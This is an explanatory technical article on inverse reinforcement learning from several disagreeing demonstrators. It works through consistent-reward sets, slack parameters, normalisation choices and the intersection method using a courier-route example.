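# Combining demonstrations from experts who disagree by intersecting the reward functions consistent with each

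## The problem: several experts, one agent, conflicting behaviour

Learning from demonstration methods train an artificial agent without first writing down what counts as doing well. A designer records someone who can already do the task, and the agent learns how to behave from the recordings. This suits tasks that people find easier to perform than to describe. Driving is the standard example. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) list some of the things a highway driver trades off: the gap to the car in front, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, speed, a slight preference for the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. They note that although they both could drive, neither was confident that he could put numbers on those trade-offs.

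Much of the theory assumes a single expert, meaning any person or program, not necessarily perfect, whose behaviour the agent learns from. Real recordings usually come from several experts, and competent people do the same task differently. For example, one driver may overtake a lorry while another stays behind it. If both drivers are competent, the agent could copy one of them, average their behaviour, or look for a behaviour that neither showed. The right choice depends on why the drivers differed, which often can't be determined from the recordings alone.

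### Policies, features and value

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which models a task as a series of steps. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a car's position and speed together with the traffic around it. The agent picks an action, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and that action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. For example, part of a driving policy might be to brake when the gap falls below two seconds. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Later rewards count for less because a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

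Abbeel and Ng, like much of the work that followed, build the reward from features. A feature measures an aspect of a state on a scale from 0 to 1, such as whether the car is in the middle lane or whether it has just hit another car. If φ(s) is the list of features in state s, and w is the list of reward weights, one per feature, then the reward is the weighted sum R(s) = w·φ(s). The weights determine the trade-offs between features, such as how many minutes of delay a quieter street is worth.

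A policy's value is the discounted reward it collects on average. Since the weights are the same at every step n, they come out of the sum:

value of π = E[Σ γⁿ w·φ(sₙ)] = w·E[Σ γⁿ φ(sₙ)] = w·μ(π)

The vector μ(π) holds the feature totals of policy π, meaning the expected discounted sum of each feature. Papers call these totals feature expectations. Two policies with the same totals have the same value under every linear reward, even if they behave differently. Abbeel and Ng estimate an expert's totals by adding up the discounted features along each recorded run and averaging over the runs. An agent can also mix two policies by flipping a coin once at the start and following the chosen policy to the end. The mixture's totals are the average of the two policies' totals, weighted by the probability of choosing each policy.

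For example, a courier robot can cross a town by three routes, and the only features that matter are time saved and quiet for the people who live along the way. Time saved has weight t and quiet has weight 1−t, with t between 0 and 1.

| Route | Time saved | Quiet kept | Value at weight t | Who takes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 2 + 8t | Expert 1 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 10 − 8t | Expert 2 |
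| C | 7 | 7 | 7 | nobody |

The numbers are feature totals, with a discount of 0.9 per delivery. A feature at its maximum of 1 on every delivery totals 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so no route can be faster than A or quieter than B. A robot that flips a fair coin between A and C has totals (8.5, 4.5). The robot has recordings of two human couriers doing this job. Expert 1 takes A and expert 2 takes B.

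### Why behaviour does not fix a reward

There are two broad ways to use such recordings. One is imitation learning in the narrow sense, which derives a policy directly from demonstrations. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, uses the recordings to train a predictor of the expert's action in each state. But Abbeel and Ng note that retracing an expert's path on a highway would fail because the traffic is different each time.

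Inverse reinforcement learning first infers which reward the expert was pursuing, then plans for that reward. Economists have worked on the same inference problem for decades. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) gives the examples of a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers and wants to infer their preferences, and a health economist who does the same with physicians' treatment decisions. Learning the reward is useful because it can apply in new situations, so an agent can use it to work out what to do on a road the expert never drove.

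The expert's behaviour does not determine the reward, because a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. Ng and Russell (2000) called this degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Some of this ambiguity is trivial. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal and that rescaling a reward does not change which behaviour is optimal. In the courier example the weights sum to one, which rules out rescaling and the all-zero reward.

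The ambiguity remains even if expert 1 is a flawless optimiser. Route A is at least as good as C when 2 + 8t is at least 7, which means t is at least 0.625, and for those values it also beats B. So every t from 0.625 to 1 fits what expert 1 did. A thousand more recordings of expert 1 choosing among the same three routes would not narrow that range. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies this kind of ambiguity, which remains in the limit of infinite data.

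Ng and Russell used a heuristic to choose among the rewards that fit the observed policy, preferring one that separates that policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. A more recent approach is to keep the whole set of rewards that fit, which Lazzati and Metelli (2025) call the feasible set in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*.

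Does the ambiguity matter? With one expert and an unchanged task, often not. Skalse and Abate observe that a learner who only wants a good policy needs no more than a reward with the right optimal policies, and every t above 0.625 recommends route A. Abbeel and Ng have a stronger argument, which bypasses the reward altogether. If the agent finds a policy whose feature totals lie within a distance δ of the expert's, then for any weights of length at most 1,

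|w·μ(π) − w·μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ δ.

The algorithm may never recover the expert's true reward, but the agent still does about as well as the expert under that reward.

Uncertainty about the weight can matter when the task changes. Suppose the town opens a fourth route with totals (9, 5). The new route is better than A at t = 0.7, where it is worth 7.8 and A is worth 7.6, but worse at t = 0.9, where it is worth 8.6 and A is worth 9.2. Expert 1's behaviour is consistent with both weights, so we can't tell from it which of these two routes the agent should prefer.

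A second expert also causes problems, even if the town stays the same. No policy can match both experts, because it would need totals of (10, 2) and (2, 10) at once. Going back to the rewards doesn't help either. Expert 2's choice of B is optimal only if t is at most 0.375, while expert 1's choice requires t to be at least 0.625. At least one of these assumptions must therefore be dropped: that both experts chose perfectly, that both faced the same situation, or that both wanted the same thing.

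### Three reasons why experts differ

The experts may share a goal but fall short of it in different ways. Suppose the right weight is t = 0.5. Then C is the best route, with a value of 7, while A and B each have a value of 6. Both couriers are slightly wrong, in opposite directions, and neither has shown the best policy.

In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) build a model on this assumption, using drivers of electric vehicles as an example of people whose skill varies widely. The model assumes that everyone shares one best policy. Each demonstrator has an unknown level of expertise, which is the probability that the action recorded in any given state came from that policy. The other actions come from a single worse policy, also assumed to be common to everyone. Expertise ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 in one experiment and from 0.05 to 0.15 in another, where most of the actions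 the agent sees therefore come from the worse policy.

Experts can err for different reasons, though. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, mention limited skill, scarce resources and corrupted data, and also consider specialists. In one version of their grid-world test, a maze-like task with 20 portals that jump across the map, each demonstrator knows how to use only one portal and behaves as if the other 19 did not exist. Looking for the best demonstrator is of little use here, because each is good in a different part of the map.

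**Different circumstances.** The experts share a goal and may pursue it perfectly, but the agent saw them in different situations. Suppose both couriers have t = 0.75, which makes A worth 8, C worth 7 and B worth 4. Expert 2's recordings date from a month when roadworks cut the time saved on A and C to 1. Route B was then both the fastest and the quietest, so anyone would have taken it, whatever their t. An agent that didn't know about the roadworks would wrongly infer that the experts disagreed. Once the agent knows about them, the conflict disappears and only expert 1's evidence for A remains.

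Variety of this sort can help. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) cites an earlier finding that behaviour recorded across several tasks leaves the reward less ambiguous. A courier who took A on ordinary days and the new (9, 5) route once it opened would have narrowed t to between 0.625 and 0.75.

**Different wants.** The experts may have different weights. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two drivers, one of whom puts speed first and the other safety. In the paper's model neither is making a mistake, because both policies are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy beats them on one objective without losing on another. In the courier's town this would be an expert 1 with t = 0.9 and an expert 2 with t = 0.1. Each takes the best route by their own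 weights and gets 9.2 from it. Each would get 2.8 from the other's route and 7 from C. The robot can learn all of this and still have no way to choose a route, because there is no single correct t. Whether it should settle on C depends on what it owes each expert, which more recordings cannot determine.

So the same two recordings, of A and of B, fit one account in which C is right, another in which A is right, and a third in which we need an argument about fairness before we can say what is right. The difficulty extends beyond toy examples. Kim and colleagues and Sheebaelhamd and colleagues both motivate their work with the data that companies use to fine-tune language models and with demonstrations for robots. Kim and colleagues treat the people behind such data as performing one task imperfectly, while Sheebaelhamd and colleagues treat each person as acting on a distinct, often unstated,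 utility. Both assumptions are probably partly true of any large dataset, but they justify different methods, and we have to choose between them on grounds outside the data.

### Intersect, average or vote

One way to handle the disagreement is to treat each expert's behaviour as a constraint on the reward weights, keep the weights that satisfy every constraint, and choose a policy that does well under all the remaining weights. This is the intersection method. A second way is to average, which in practice mostly means merging everyone's demonstrations into one dataset and fitting a single policy or reward to it. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues prove that this can go badly wrong when experts conflict. The third is to vote. Each expert, or the reward inferred from each expert, counts as a vote for an option, and the agent follows the option with the most votes. Huang, Wu, Precup and Cai (2018)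 proposed the intersection method in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, and claimed as one of its advantages that it can combine demonstrations from several experts "even though they may disagree with each other".

That claim should be read alongside the paper's model. Each expert works in its own environment and may fall short of the best possible value there by some declared amount, but all the environments share one set of true weights because the experts are all doing the same task. The model therefore allows for experts who make different mistakes or face different circumstances, but not for experts who want different things. The disagreement is even milder in the paper's test with two experts. The test uses cartpole, a standard control problem in which a cart slides along a track to keep a pole upright, with a block added on either side of the centre. One expert had performed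 well with only the left-hand block present, the other with only the right-hand one. Both preferred to travel to the right, so although they had met different obstacles, it is hard to find anything they disagreed about.

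## Turning one expert's behaviour into a constraint on rewards

The intersection method makes one assumption about each expert: under the true reward, the expert's policy is worth at most ε less than the best policy available. The number ε is the slack. The designer declares it in advance, as an upper bound on how far the expert falls short. If μ_E stands for the expert's feature totals, then reward weights w are consistent with the expert when

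w·μ_E ≥ w·μ − ε, for every μ that some policy can achieve.

The weights that meet this condition form the consistent-reward set. Huang and colleagues call it the consistent reward polytope, and later papers mostly call it the feasible reward set.

With a slack of 2 in the courier's town, expert 1's route A, worth 2 + 8t, must be worth at least C's 7 minus 2 and at least B's 10 − 8t minus 2. Both conditions require t to be at least 0.375, so expert 1 allows every t from 0.375 to 1. By the same arithmetic, expert 2, who uses B, allows every t from 0 to 0.625. Without slack, expert 1's lower limit was 0.625 and expert 2's upper limit was 0.375.

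### One inequality per alternative policy

Rearranging the condition gives w·(μ_E − μ) ≥ −ε. For any given alternative policy, μ is a fixed list of numbers, so this is a linear inequality in the weights. The weights that satisfy it form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Each alternative policy gives one half-space, and the consistent-reward set is the intersection of these half-spaces.

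The set is therefore convex, which means that if w₁ and w₂ are both consistent, so is any weighted average of them. For a given alternative policy, the left-hand side for the average is the average of the left-hand sides for w₁ and w₂. Both are at least −ε, so their average is too.

The inequalities depend only on the differences μ_E − μ, so they don't constrain the weight of a feature that no policy in the expert's environment can change. If all three routes crossed the same noisy bridge, for example, its contribution would cancel from every comparison, and we couldn't infer from the couriers' choices how much the bridge matters.

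Convexity also depends on the slack being a one-sided bound. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, consider experts whose shortfall lies between a lower limit L and an upper limit U. Suppose a third courier takes route C, and we know that the shortfall is between 1 and 2. The courier might care a great deal about quiet, with t from 0.125 to 0.25, or about speed, with t from 0.75 to 0.875. Values in between don't fit, because C's shortfall there is less than 1. Knowing that an expert is definitely imperfect is informative, but it splits the set of consistent rewards in two, and the intersection method can't use it in that form.

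Huang and colleagues mention a variant in which the expert reaches at least a fraction 1 − ε of the best possible value:

w·μ_E ≥ (1 − ε) w·μ, for every achievable μ.

If expert 1 gets at least 80% of the optimum, then 2 + 8t must be at least 0.8 × 7 = 5.6, so t is at least 0.45. The comparison with B gives a weaker limit. Each alternative policy still contributes a half-space. As the paper notes, the variant needs positive values. If every policy has a negative value and the best is worth −10, then 80% of the best is −8, which even a perfect expert can't reach.

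### Testing a proposed reward

Listing all the inequalities is impractical for most tasks. The list can omit policies that mix others at random, because their inequalities are averages of ones already on it, but that still leaves an inequality for every deterministic policy. A 10-by-10 grid with four moves in each cell has 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10⁶⁰.

Huang and colleagues avoid the list with a test that takes one proposed weight vector w′ at a time:

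1. Solve the decision process with w′ as the reward, and record the feature totals μ′ of the best policy.
2. Compare the best value, w′·μ′, with the expert's value plus the slack, w′·μ_E + ε.
3. If the best value is no larger, answer "yes": w′ is consistent.
4. Otherwise answer "no" and return the half-space w·(μ_E − μ′) ≥ −ε. Every consistent weight vector lies inside it, and w′ lies outside.

Solving the decision process once, to find the best policy under w′, is enough to compare the expert with every policy. If the expert's return is within ε of the best policy's, it is at most ε below any other policy's.

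Suppose we propose t = 0.3 for expert 1, with slack 2. Route B is best at 7.6, while A is worth 4.4. Since 7.6 exceeds 4.4 + 2 = 6.4, the answer is "no". The returned half-space comes from comparing A with B and gives t ≥ 0.375, which rules out every wrong value of t after one guess. With zero slack, it takes two guesses. The first, again 0.3, returns only t ≥ 0.5. The second, 0.55, fails against route C and returns t ≥ 0.625, which is the true limit.

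A procedure of this kind is a separation oracle. Algorithms such as the ellipsoid method can optimise over a convex set using only the oracle's outputs, without an explicit description of the set.

If the solver can miss the optimum by up to η, the test still never rejects a consistent reward, because under such a reward the expert falls at most ε short of any achievable policy, including the one the solver finds. But the test can accept rewards that are consistent only with a slack of ε + η. Huang and colleagues call the result a "weird separation oracle", since the accepted points need not form a convex set. The test may accept two nearby points because the solver does badly at both, then reject their midpoint because the solver does well there.

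Kim and colleagues replace the long list of policies in a different way, with a linear program. They give every state–action pair its own reward r(s,a) and describe the expert by d_E, the discounted share of time that the expert spends on each pair. A reward is consistent with one demonstrator if there is some function v, assigning a number to each state, for which

v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′), for every state s and action a,

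(1 − γ) E[v(s₀)] − r·d_E ≤ ε,

where P gives the probabilities of the next state and s₀ is the starting state. Any v that satisfies the first line is at least as high as the best achievable value from each state, and the best achievable value itself satisfies it. So if some v passes both lines, the true optimum is within ε of the expert. Conversely, if the optimum is within ε, then v can simply be the optimal value function.

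The courier's town has one state, so v is a single number. Without the factor 1 − γ, which only changes the units, v must be at least the value of every route and at most 2 above the value of A. At t = 0.5, any v from 7 to 8 satisfies both conditions. At t = 0.3, v would have to be at least 7.6 and at most 6.4, which is impossible, so the reward at t = 0.3 is excluded.

For the 10-by-10 grid, this means 401 inequalities instead of 10⁶⁰. They are linear in r and v together, so an ordinary solver can search over rewards directly. However, the agent must know or estimate the transition probabilities, whereas the membership test works with any method that finds good policies.

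### How much slack to declare

For expert 1, a slack of 1 allows t from 0.5 upwards, and a slack of 4 allows t from 0.25 upwards. A slack of 8 allows every t, because A is never more than 8 worse than the best route, so we learn nothing from the recordings. A slack that is too small can exclude the true reward. If the true weight is t = 0.5, A falls 1 short of C, so any slack below 1 excludes the true reward, and no later step of the method can restore it.

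Zero slack is particularly brittle. Lazzati and colleagues give the example of someone who picks a muffin over a cake. Two candidate rewards both give the cake 1, but the first gives the muffin 0.99 and the second gives it 0. Zero slack rules out both, although the first nearly explains the choice. An earlier conference paper, *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024), calls this a "hard" notion of compatibility.

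A construction in *Reward Compatibility* shows how much a single lapse by the expert can shrink the set of consistent rewards. There are S equally likely states and two actions, and the reward for taking the first action is a single weight θ between −1 and 1. An expert who takes the first action everywhere is consistent with every θ from 0 to 1. If the expert takes the other action in one state, only θ = 0 remains consistent, even though the lapse lowers the expected reward by at most 1/S. With a million states, a slack of one millionth would restore the whole range from 0 to 1.

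Choosing ε is difficult because it bounds a loss under the true reward, which is unknown. The papers offer advice but no rule. Kim and colleagues suggest treating an unknown slack as a tuning parameter, starting with a mild value and lowering it gradually while watching validation performance and how badly the learned reward violates the constraints. This requires some measure of performance besides the learned reward. Their paper lists better methods of choosing the slack as an open problem. Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, tie the choice to confidence in the recordings, with a larger ε for severely biased experts.

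When the right amount of slack is unclear, it seems better to allow too much. Too much slack leaves the agent with more candidate rewards than necessary, but too little can exclude the true reward, and the method's guarantees for the remaining rewards may then not hold for the true one.

Estimation error is a further reason for slack. The agent never sees μ_E itself, only an average over a limited number of recordings, and it may also have to estimate the best achievable value. Lazzati and colleagues treat the expert's shortfall under a reward as a score, and work out what happens when the agent tests an estimate of it. Suppose that, with high probability, the estimate is off by at most e for every reward. If the agent accepts all rewards with an estimated shortfall of at most ε + e, then

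- it keeps every reward whose true shortfall is at most ε, and
- it admits none whose true shortfall exceeds ε + 2e.

Subtracting the error e instead would guarantee that every accepted reward is truly consistent, but it might exclude the true reward. The intersection method should therefore add e.

Suppose the recordings give each of expert 1's feature totals to within 0.25. Because the two weights are non-negative and sum to one, the error in A's value is at most 0.25. The agent knows the best route's value exactly here, so it tests with a slack of 2.25. It keeps every t from 0.375 up and accepts none below about 0.344.

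That precision can take thousands of recordings. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives a figure of about 3,500 for 95% confidence if the totals in a single recording can fall anywhere between 0 and 10. Halving the error takes four times as many. These are worst-case figures, and far fewer recordings would be enough for couriers who do nearly the same thing every day.

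Recordings that stop early add another error. In Kim and colleagues' grid-world test, each recording lasts 40 steps and the discount factor is 0.95, so the steps after the fortieth carry 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, of the total weight. With rewards of at most 1, a truncated estimate can underestimate a demonstrator's value by up to 0.13 on their scale, more than the slack of 0.1 they declare.

### The scale of the weights

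A slack of 2 means two units of reward, and so far the unit has been set by the convention that the courier's weights are non-negative and sum to one. The method has problems without a convention of this kind.

If w is the zero vector, every policy is worth 0, the condition becomes 0 ≥ −ε, and the zero reward is consistent with every expert. Positive slack makes the problem worse. Multiplying w by a positive number c also multiplies the expert's shortfall by c, so any reward passes once it is scaled down enough. For example, expert 1's behaviour is strong evidence against a reward with weight 0 on time and 1 on quiet, under which route A falls short by 8. Dividing both weights by four leaves the trade-off unchanged but reduces the shortfall to 2, which the slack permits.

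More generally, each feature total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so any w is consistent if the absolute values of its entries sum to at most ε(1 − γ), whatever the expert did.

Because the set always contains the zero reward, it is never empty, and neither is the intersection of several such sets, so the method can't detect that the experts contradict each other. If the agent judges a policy by its value under the worst reward in the set, that value can never exceed zero. In the courier's town, if the weights can be any non-negative numbers, all three routes have a worst-case value of exactly 0, so this criterion can't be used to rank them.

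Huang and colleagues restrict every weight to lie between −1 and 1. This stops rewards from growing without limit but still lets them shrink, which one of their proofs requires. To correct for an approximate solver's errors, they multiply an accepted w by ε/(ε + η), which always brings it back into the set. If the weights had to sum to one, the scaled vector would violate that constraint, and the proof would need a different argument for this step.

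Inverse optimisation, the branch of operations research that infers an objective from observed decisions, has the same problem with zero. *Inverse optimization for the recovery of constraint parameters* (2018) adds a normalisation constraint to rule out the trivial solution. There are several ways of doing this for reward weights, and they give different answers even in the courier's town:

| Remedy | What expert 1 allows | What it requires |
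|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights that sum to one, slack 2 | t ≥ 0.375 | Knowing the sign of every weight |
| Weight on time fixed at 1, slack 2 | t ≥ 0.5 | A feature that certainly matters |
| Relative form, expert reaches 80% of the optimum | t ≥ 0.45 | Positive values |

Kim and colleagues require the weights to sum to one. This rule excludes zero and, because it is linear, keeps the set convex. When weights can have either sign, the obvious counterpart is to require their absolute values to sum to one, as Prasad and colleagues do. But the set is then no longer convex, because w and −w can both qualify while their average, zero, does not. *An Ensemble Learning Framework for Model Fitting and Evaluation* (2018) finds the same difference in inverse linear optimisation. With non-negative weights, the problem is a single linear program. In general, the normalisation is the only non-convex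 part of the problem, and the solver has to divide the space into pieces.

The rule can also become weak when there are many weights. Kim and colleagues' grid has 400 cells and five actions, so a total reward of 1 is spread over 2,000 cell-action pairs. If no pair gets more than 0.1, no policy can be worth more than 0.1 on their scale, and the reward passes with a slack of 0.1 whatever the demonstrators did. A reward that is equal for every pair passes in this way. Kim and colleagues recognise that such uninformative rewards survive, and add a criterion for choosing among the rewards that remain.

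**One fixed weight.** Setting the weight on time to 1 leaves only the weight on quiet, q, to find. Route A is now worth 10 + 2q and C is worth 7 + 7q, so a slack of 2 allows q up to 1, which corresponds to t ≥ 0.5. The range is narrower than before because weights of (1, 1) are twice as large as weights of (0.5, 0.5), while the slack is still 2. Changing the normalisation without changing the slack therefore changes what the designer assumes about the expert. This remedy makes the slack easier to judge, because a slack of 2 means that expert 1 loses no more than the equivalent of two units of time saved.

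In the **relative form**, rescaling w changes both sides equally, so small rewards get no special treatment. The zero vector still passes, and a worst-case value still can't exceed zero, so the weights still need a normalisation, but the choice of normalisation no longer affects which trade-offs are permitted. Unlike the absolute form, the relative form can be weakened by adding a constant to every route's reward. If every route also earned a fixed bonus of 100, the choice between routes wouldn't change, but expert 1 would always get more than 90% of the optimum, and an 80% requirement would exclude nothing. For objectives that can be negative, *Inverse Optimization* (2015) handles the relative gap by solving two linear programs, one with the optimum set to 1 and one with it set to −1, and keeping the better solution.

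The 2018 experiments by Huang and colleagues seem to rely on a fixed weight, although the formal definition has none. In their grid-world test, reaching the target is worth 10, and in their cartpole test the agent earns 1 for every step it survives. If the agent treats these known rewards as given, they set the unit for the unknown ones and rule out the all-zero reward. Each grid-world step carries a penalty between 0 and 0.5 depending on the terrain, so the slack of 0.5 is about the penalty for one step on the worst terrain. This slack is generous, since the expert in the results they display was optimal for its own grid.

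### Vetting a reward that a designer proposes

Prasad and colleagues instead use the consistent-reward set to check rewards that a designer proposes. Their motivating case is weaning hospital patients off mechanical ventilators, where the agent can't try out a new policy and has only records of past treatment. It must therefore rely on off-policy evaluation, which means estimating a policy's value from data collected under other policies. The method checks whether a proposed reward leads to a policy that the records contain enough data to evaluate.

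The first check, consistency with past practice, requires the value of the learned policy to lie between w·μ_b/(1 + ε) and w·μ_b/(1 − ε), where μ_b is the feature totals of the recorded behaviour. The paper describes these limits as guardrails, meant to keep performance similar to what clinicians achieved without assuming that they were close to optimal. If values were positive and calculated exactly, the learned policy could never fall below the lower limit, because the best policy under w is worth at least as much as the recorded one. In practice its estimated value can fall below the limit, because the agent estimates the new policy's totals by reweighting recorded steps, and those estimates are noisy.

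The second check is whether the records allow a confident estimate of the learned policy's value. A reward is evaluable if a statistical lower bound on that value is at least 1 − Δ times the estimate. Rewards that pass both checks are admissible. The same membership test works with little change, and if the designer's proposed weights fail it, the algorithm looks for the nearest admissible weights.

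The authors illustrate the two checks on a two-dimensional map where the true reward favours the top-right corner equally in both directions, using 1,000 recordings of an expert who sometimes drifts left by mistake. Half of the weights they tried count as consistent when ε is 17 or more, but only the true weights do when ε is 1. Tightening Δ to 0.5 also leaves only the true weights evaluable. The thresholds for ε are hard to reconcile with the printed formula, which uses the absolute value of 1 − ε. At ε = 17, the formula would require the learned policy to be worth between 1/18 and 1/16 of the recorded one, and at ε = 1 it would set no upper limit. The experiment presumably measured ε on some other scale, so its values are not a guide to choosing the slack elsewhere.

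## Intersecting the constraints of several experts

When several experts have demonstrated a task, the agent keeps only the reward weights that pass every expert's test. These weights form the joint set, which is the intersection of the experts' consistent-reward sets. If expert i has feature totals μᵢ and slack εᵢ, then w is in the joint set when

w·μᵢ ≥ w·μ − εᵢ, for every expert i and every μ achievable in that expert's environment.

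An intersection of convex sets is convex, so the algorithms that work for one expert still work for many. Huang and colleagues combine the membership tests by requiring a proposed w to pass all of them.

If the experts share an environment, each extra expert adds little computation. The agent finds the best policy under w once and compares each expert with it. The linear program of Kim and colleagues also needs only one function v, because v stands in for the best achievable value, which is the same for every expert. On the 10-by-10 grid, the program has 401 inequalities for one expert and 410 for ten.

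The method's basic guarantee is that the true reward w* is in the joint set if all the experts serve w* and every declared slack is a valid bound. The proof takes two lines:

1. Under w*, expert i falls at most εᵢ short of the best policy, so w* is in expert i's consistent-reward set.
2. This is true for every i, so w* is in the intersection.

A policy that does well under every weight in the joint set therefore also does well under the true weight. The proof doesn't require any of the experts to be good, or to agree with each other.

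### What disagreement implies

Suppose two experts work in the same environment. Expert 1's constraint applies to every alternative policy, including expert 2's, so w·μ₁ ≥ w·μ₂ − ε₁. Expert 2's constraint gives the same inequality with the roles swapped. Together they say that

−ε₁ ≤ w·(μ₁ − μ₂) ≤ ε₂.

The two experts' policies therefore have nearly the same value under any weights in the joint set, however different they look. The method treats a disagreement as evidence that the two behaviours score nearly the same under the true reward.

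For the couriers, μ₁ − μ₂ is (8, −8), so A is worth 16t − 8 more than B. If both have a slack of 2, this difference must lie between −2 and 2, so t must lie between 0.375 and 0.625. A unit of time saved is therefore worth about as much as a unit of quiet. Each courier alone left a range of width 0.625, and together they leave one of width 0.25. If both had taken A, the range would still be 0.375 to 1, so here the agent learns more from the couriers' disagreement than it would have from their agreement.

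The inequality is necessary but not sufficient, because routes that neither expert took can narrow the set further. With a slack of 1, the inequality allows t from 0.4375 to 0.5625. But route C is worth 7 at every t, so A and B must each be worth at least 6, which requires t ≥ 0.5 for A and t ≤ 0.5 for B. Only t = 0.5 remains, and with any smaller slack the joint set would be empty.

Near-indifference is the right conclusion if the couriers share a weight of t = 0.5 and err in opposite directions, but it is wrong for both if they want different things. Suppose expert 1 has t = 0.9 and expert 2 has t = 0.1. A slack of 2 is then valid for each of them separately, but the joint set still runs from 0.375 to 0.625 and contains neither courier's weight. The agent can't tell the two cases apart from the joint set, which is the same in both.

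### Duplicates and vetoes

Repeating an expert doesn't change the intersection, because intersecting a set with itself returns the same set. If a hundred more couriers take route A with a slack of 2, each adds the same constraint as expert 1. Their recordings can help the agent estimate A's feature totals, but have no further effect once it knows them. Ignoring duplicates is useful when the dataset over-represents some experts for reasons unrelated to their skill, such as which depot installed the recorders.

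Intersecting the constraints also means that a majority can't correct a mistake. If several experts behave identically but have different slacks, only the smallest slack matters. So a single expert whose declared slack is too small can exclude the true reward, whatever the other experts did.

Suppose the true weight is t = 0.45. Routes A, B and C are then worth 5.6, 6.4 and 7. The first two couriers fall short by 1.4 and 0.6, so their slack of 2 is valid and the joint set, from 0.375 to 0.625, contains the true weight. Now a third courier takes A, and the designer declares a slack of 0, believing this courier to be flawless. Route A is optimal only if t is at least 0.625, so the joint set shrinks to the single point t = 0.625. At that weight A and C tie at 7, and the agent may well choose A, which loses 1.4 under the true reward. Because the set isn't empty, the designer gets no warning of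 the mistake. Adding more experts with valid slacks can't restore the true weight, because further intersections can only remove points.

The risk that at least one slack is invalid grows with the number of experts. If each declared slack independently has a 95% chance of being valid, the chance that all 20 experts' slacks are valid is only about 36%. More recordings can't make a badly chosen slack valid, but they can reduce estimation error, which is a smaller problem. Estimating 20 couriers' feature totals at once takes about 5,900 recordings of each, compared with about 3,500 for one courier at the same precision and confidence.

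Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give three special cases in which the designer can derive a slack without knowing the reward. Rewards in the paper lie between 0 and 1, so with a discount factor of 0.9 no policy has a value above 10, and a slack of 10 excludes no reward function.

In the first case, the expert pursues the right reward but with a different discount factor γ′. A valid slack is 2|γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)). If γ is 0.9, the slack is about 1.8 when γ′ is 0.89 and 10 when γ′ is 0.8.

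In the second case, the expert's action probabilities are close to those of an optimal expert. If ρ is the largest total difference between them in any state, the paper gives a slack of ρ/(1 − γ), which seems too small. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent earns 1 per step until it makes a certain mistake, after which it earns nothing. An expert who never makes the mistake has an expected discounted return of 10, while one who makes it 1% of the time has a return of about 9.17, a shortfall of 0.83. Here ρ is 0.02, because 1% of the probability has moved from one action to another, so the paper's formula gives a slack of only 0.2. Dividing ρ by (1 − γ)² instead always gives a valid slack, which in this example is 2.

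In the third case, the expert is optimal for the right reward but in an environment with different transition probabilities. The slack is 2γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest total difference in those probabilities. With γ = 0.9 the multiplier is 180, so a difference of 0.056 makes the slack large enough that the constraint is useless. When the agent knows the expert's environment, it is better to test the expert there.

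### Experts in different environments

In Huang and colleagues' method, the agent tests a proposed w by solving each expert's environment in turn, with the same weights but that expert's own slack. The near-indifference inequality no longer applies, because expert 1 may not have been able to do what expert 2 did.

In the roadworks example, where the true weight was t = 0.75, B was the best route at every t, so expert 2 passes the test at every t, even with zero slack. The joint set is therefore the same as expert 1's consistent-reward set. If the agent tested expert 2 against the ordinary town with a slack of 2, it would conclude that t is at most 0.625 and exclude the true weight. Using the wrong environment can therefore be as harmful as declaring too small a slack.

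Under stronger assumptions, observing experts in different environments can identify the reward almost completely. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that every expert maximises the reward plus λ times the entropy of its action probabilities, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices. Such an expert takes better actions more often, and the frequencies show how much better they are. In a one-step choice with λ = 1, if an expert picks one option 73% of the time and the other 27% of the time, the first option's reward is about 1 higher.

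In longer tasks, an action also affects which state comes next, so the frequencies reflect future value as well as immediate reward. If π(a|s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in state s, and T(s′|s,a) is the probability that state s′ comes next, then the rewards that explain the expert's policy are those of the form

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′),

where v can be any function that assigns a number to each state. One expert therefore leaves as many unknowns as there are states, a number written |S|.

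A second expert in another environment gives a second expression for the same r, with its own unknown function. Setting the two expressions equal gives one linear equation for each state and action, in 2|S| unknowns. The equations can't determine all of them, because adding a constant to every reward changes neither expert's policy. The best possible outcome is that this constant is the only thing left undetermined. To check this, write Tᵢₐ for the matrix of transition probabilities in environment i under action a, and I for the identity matrix. Then stack the rows

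[ I − γ₁T₁ₐ   I − γ₂T₂ₐ ]

for all the actions a. The two experts identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the resulting matrix has rank 2|S| − 1.

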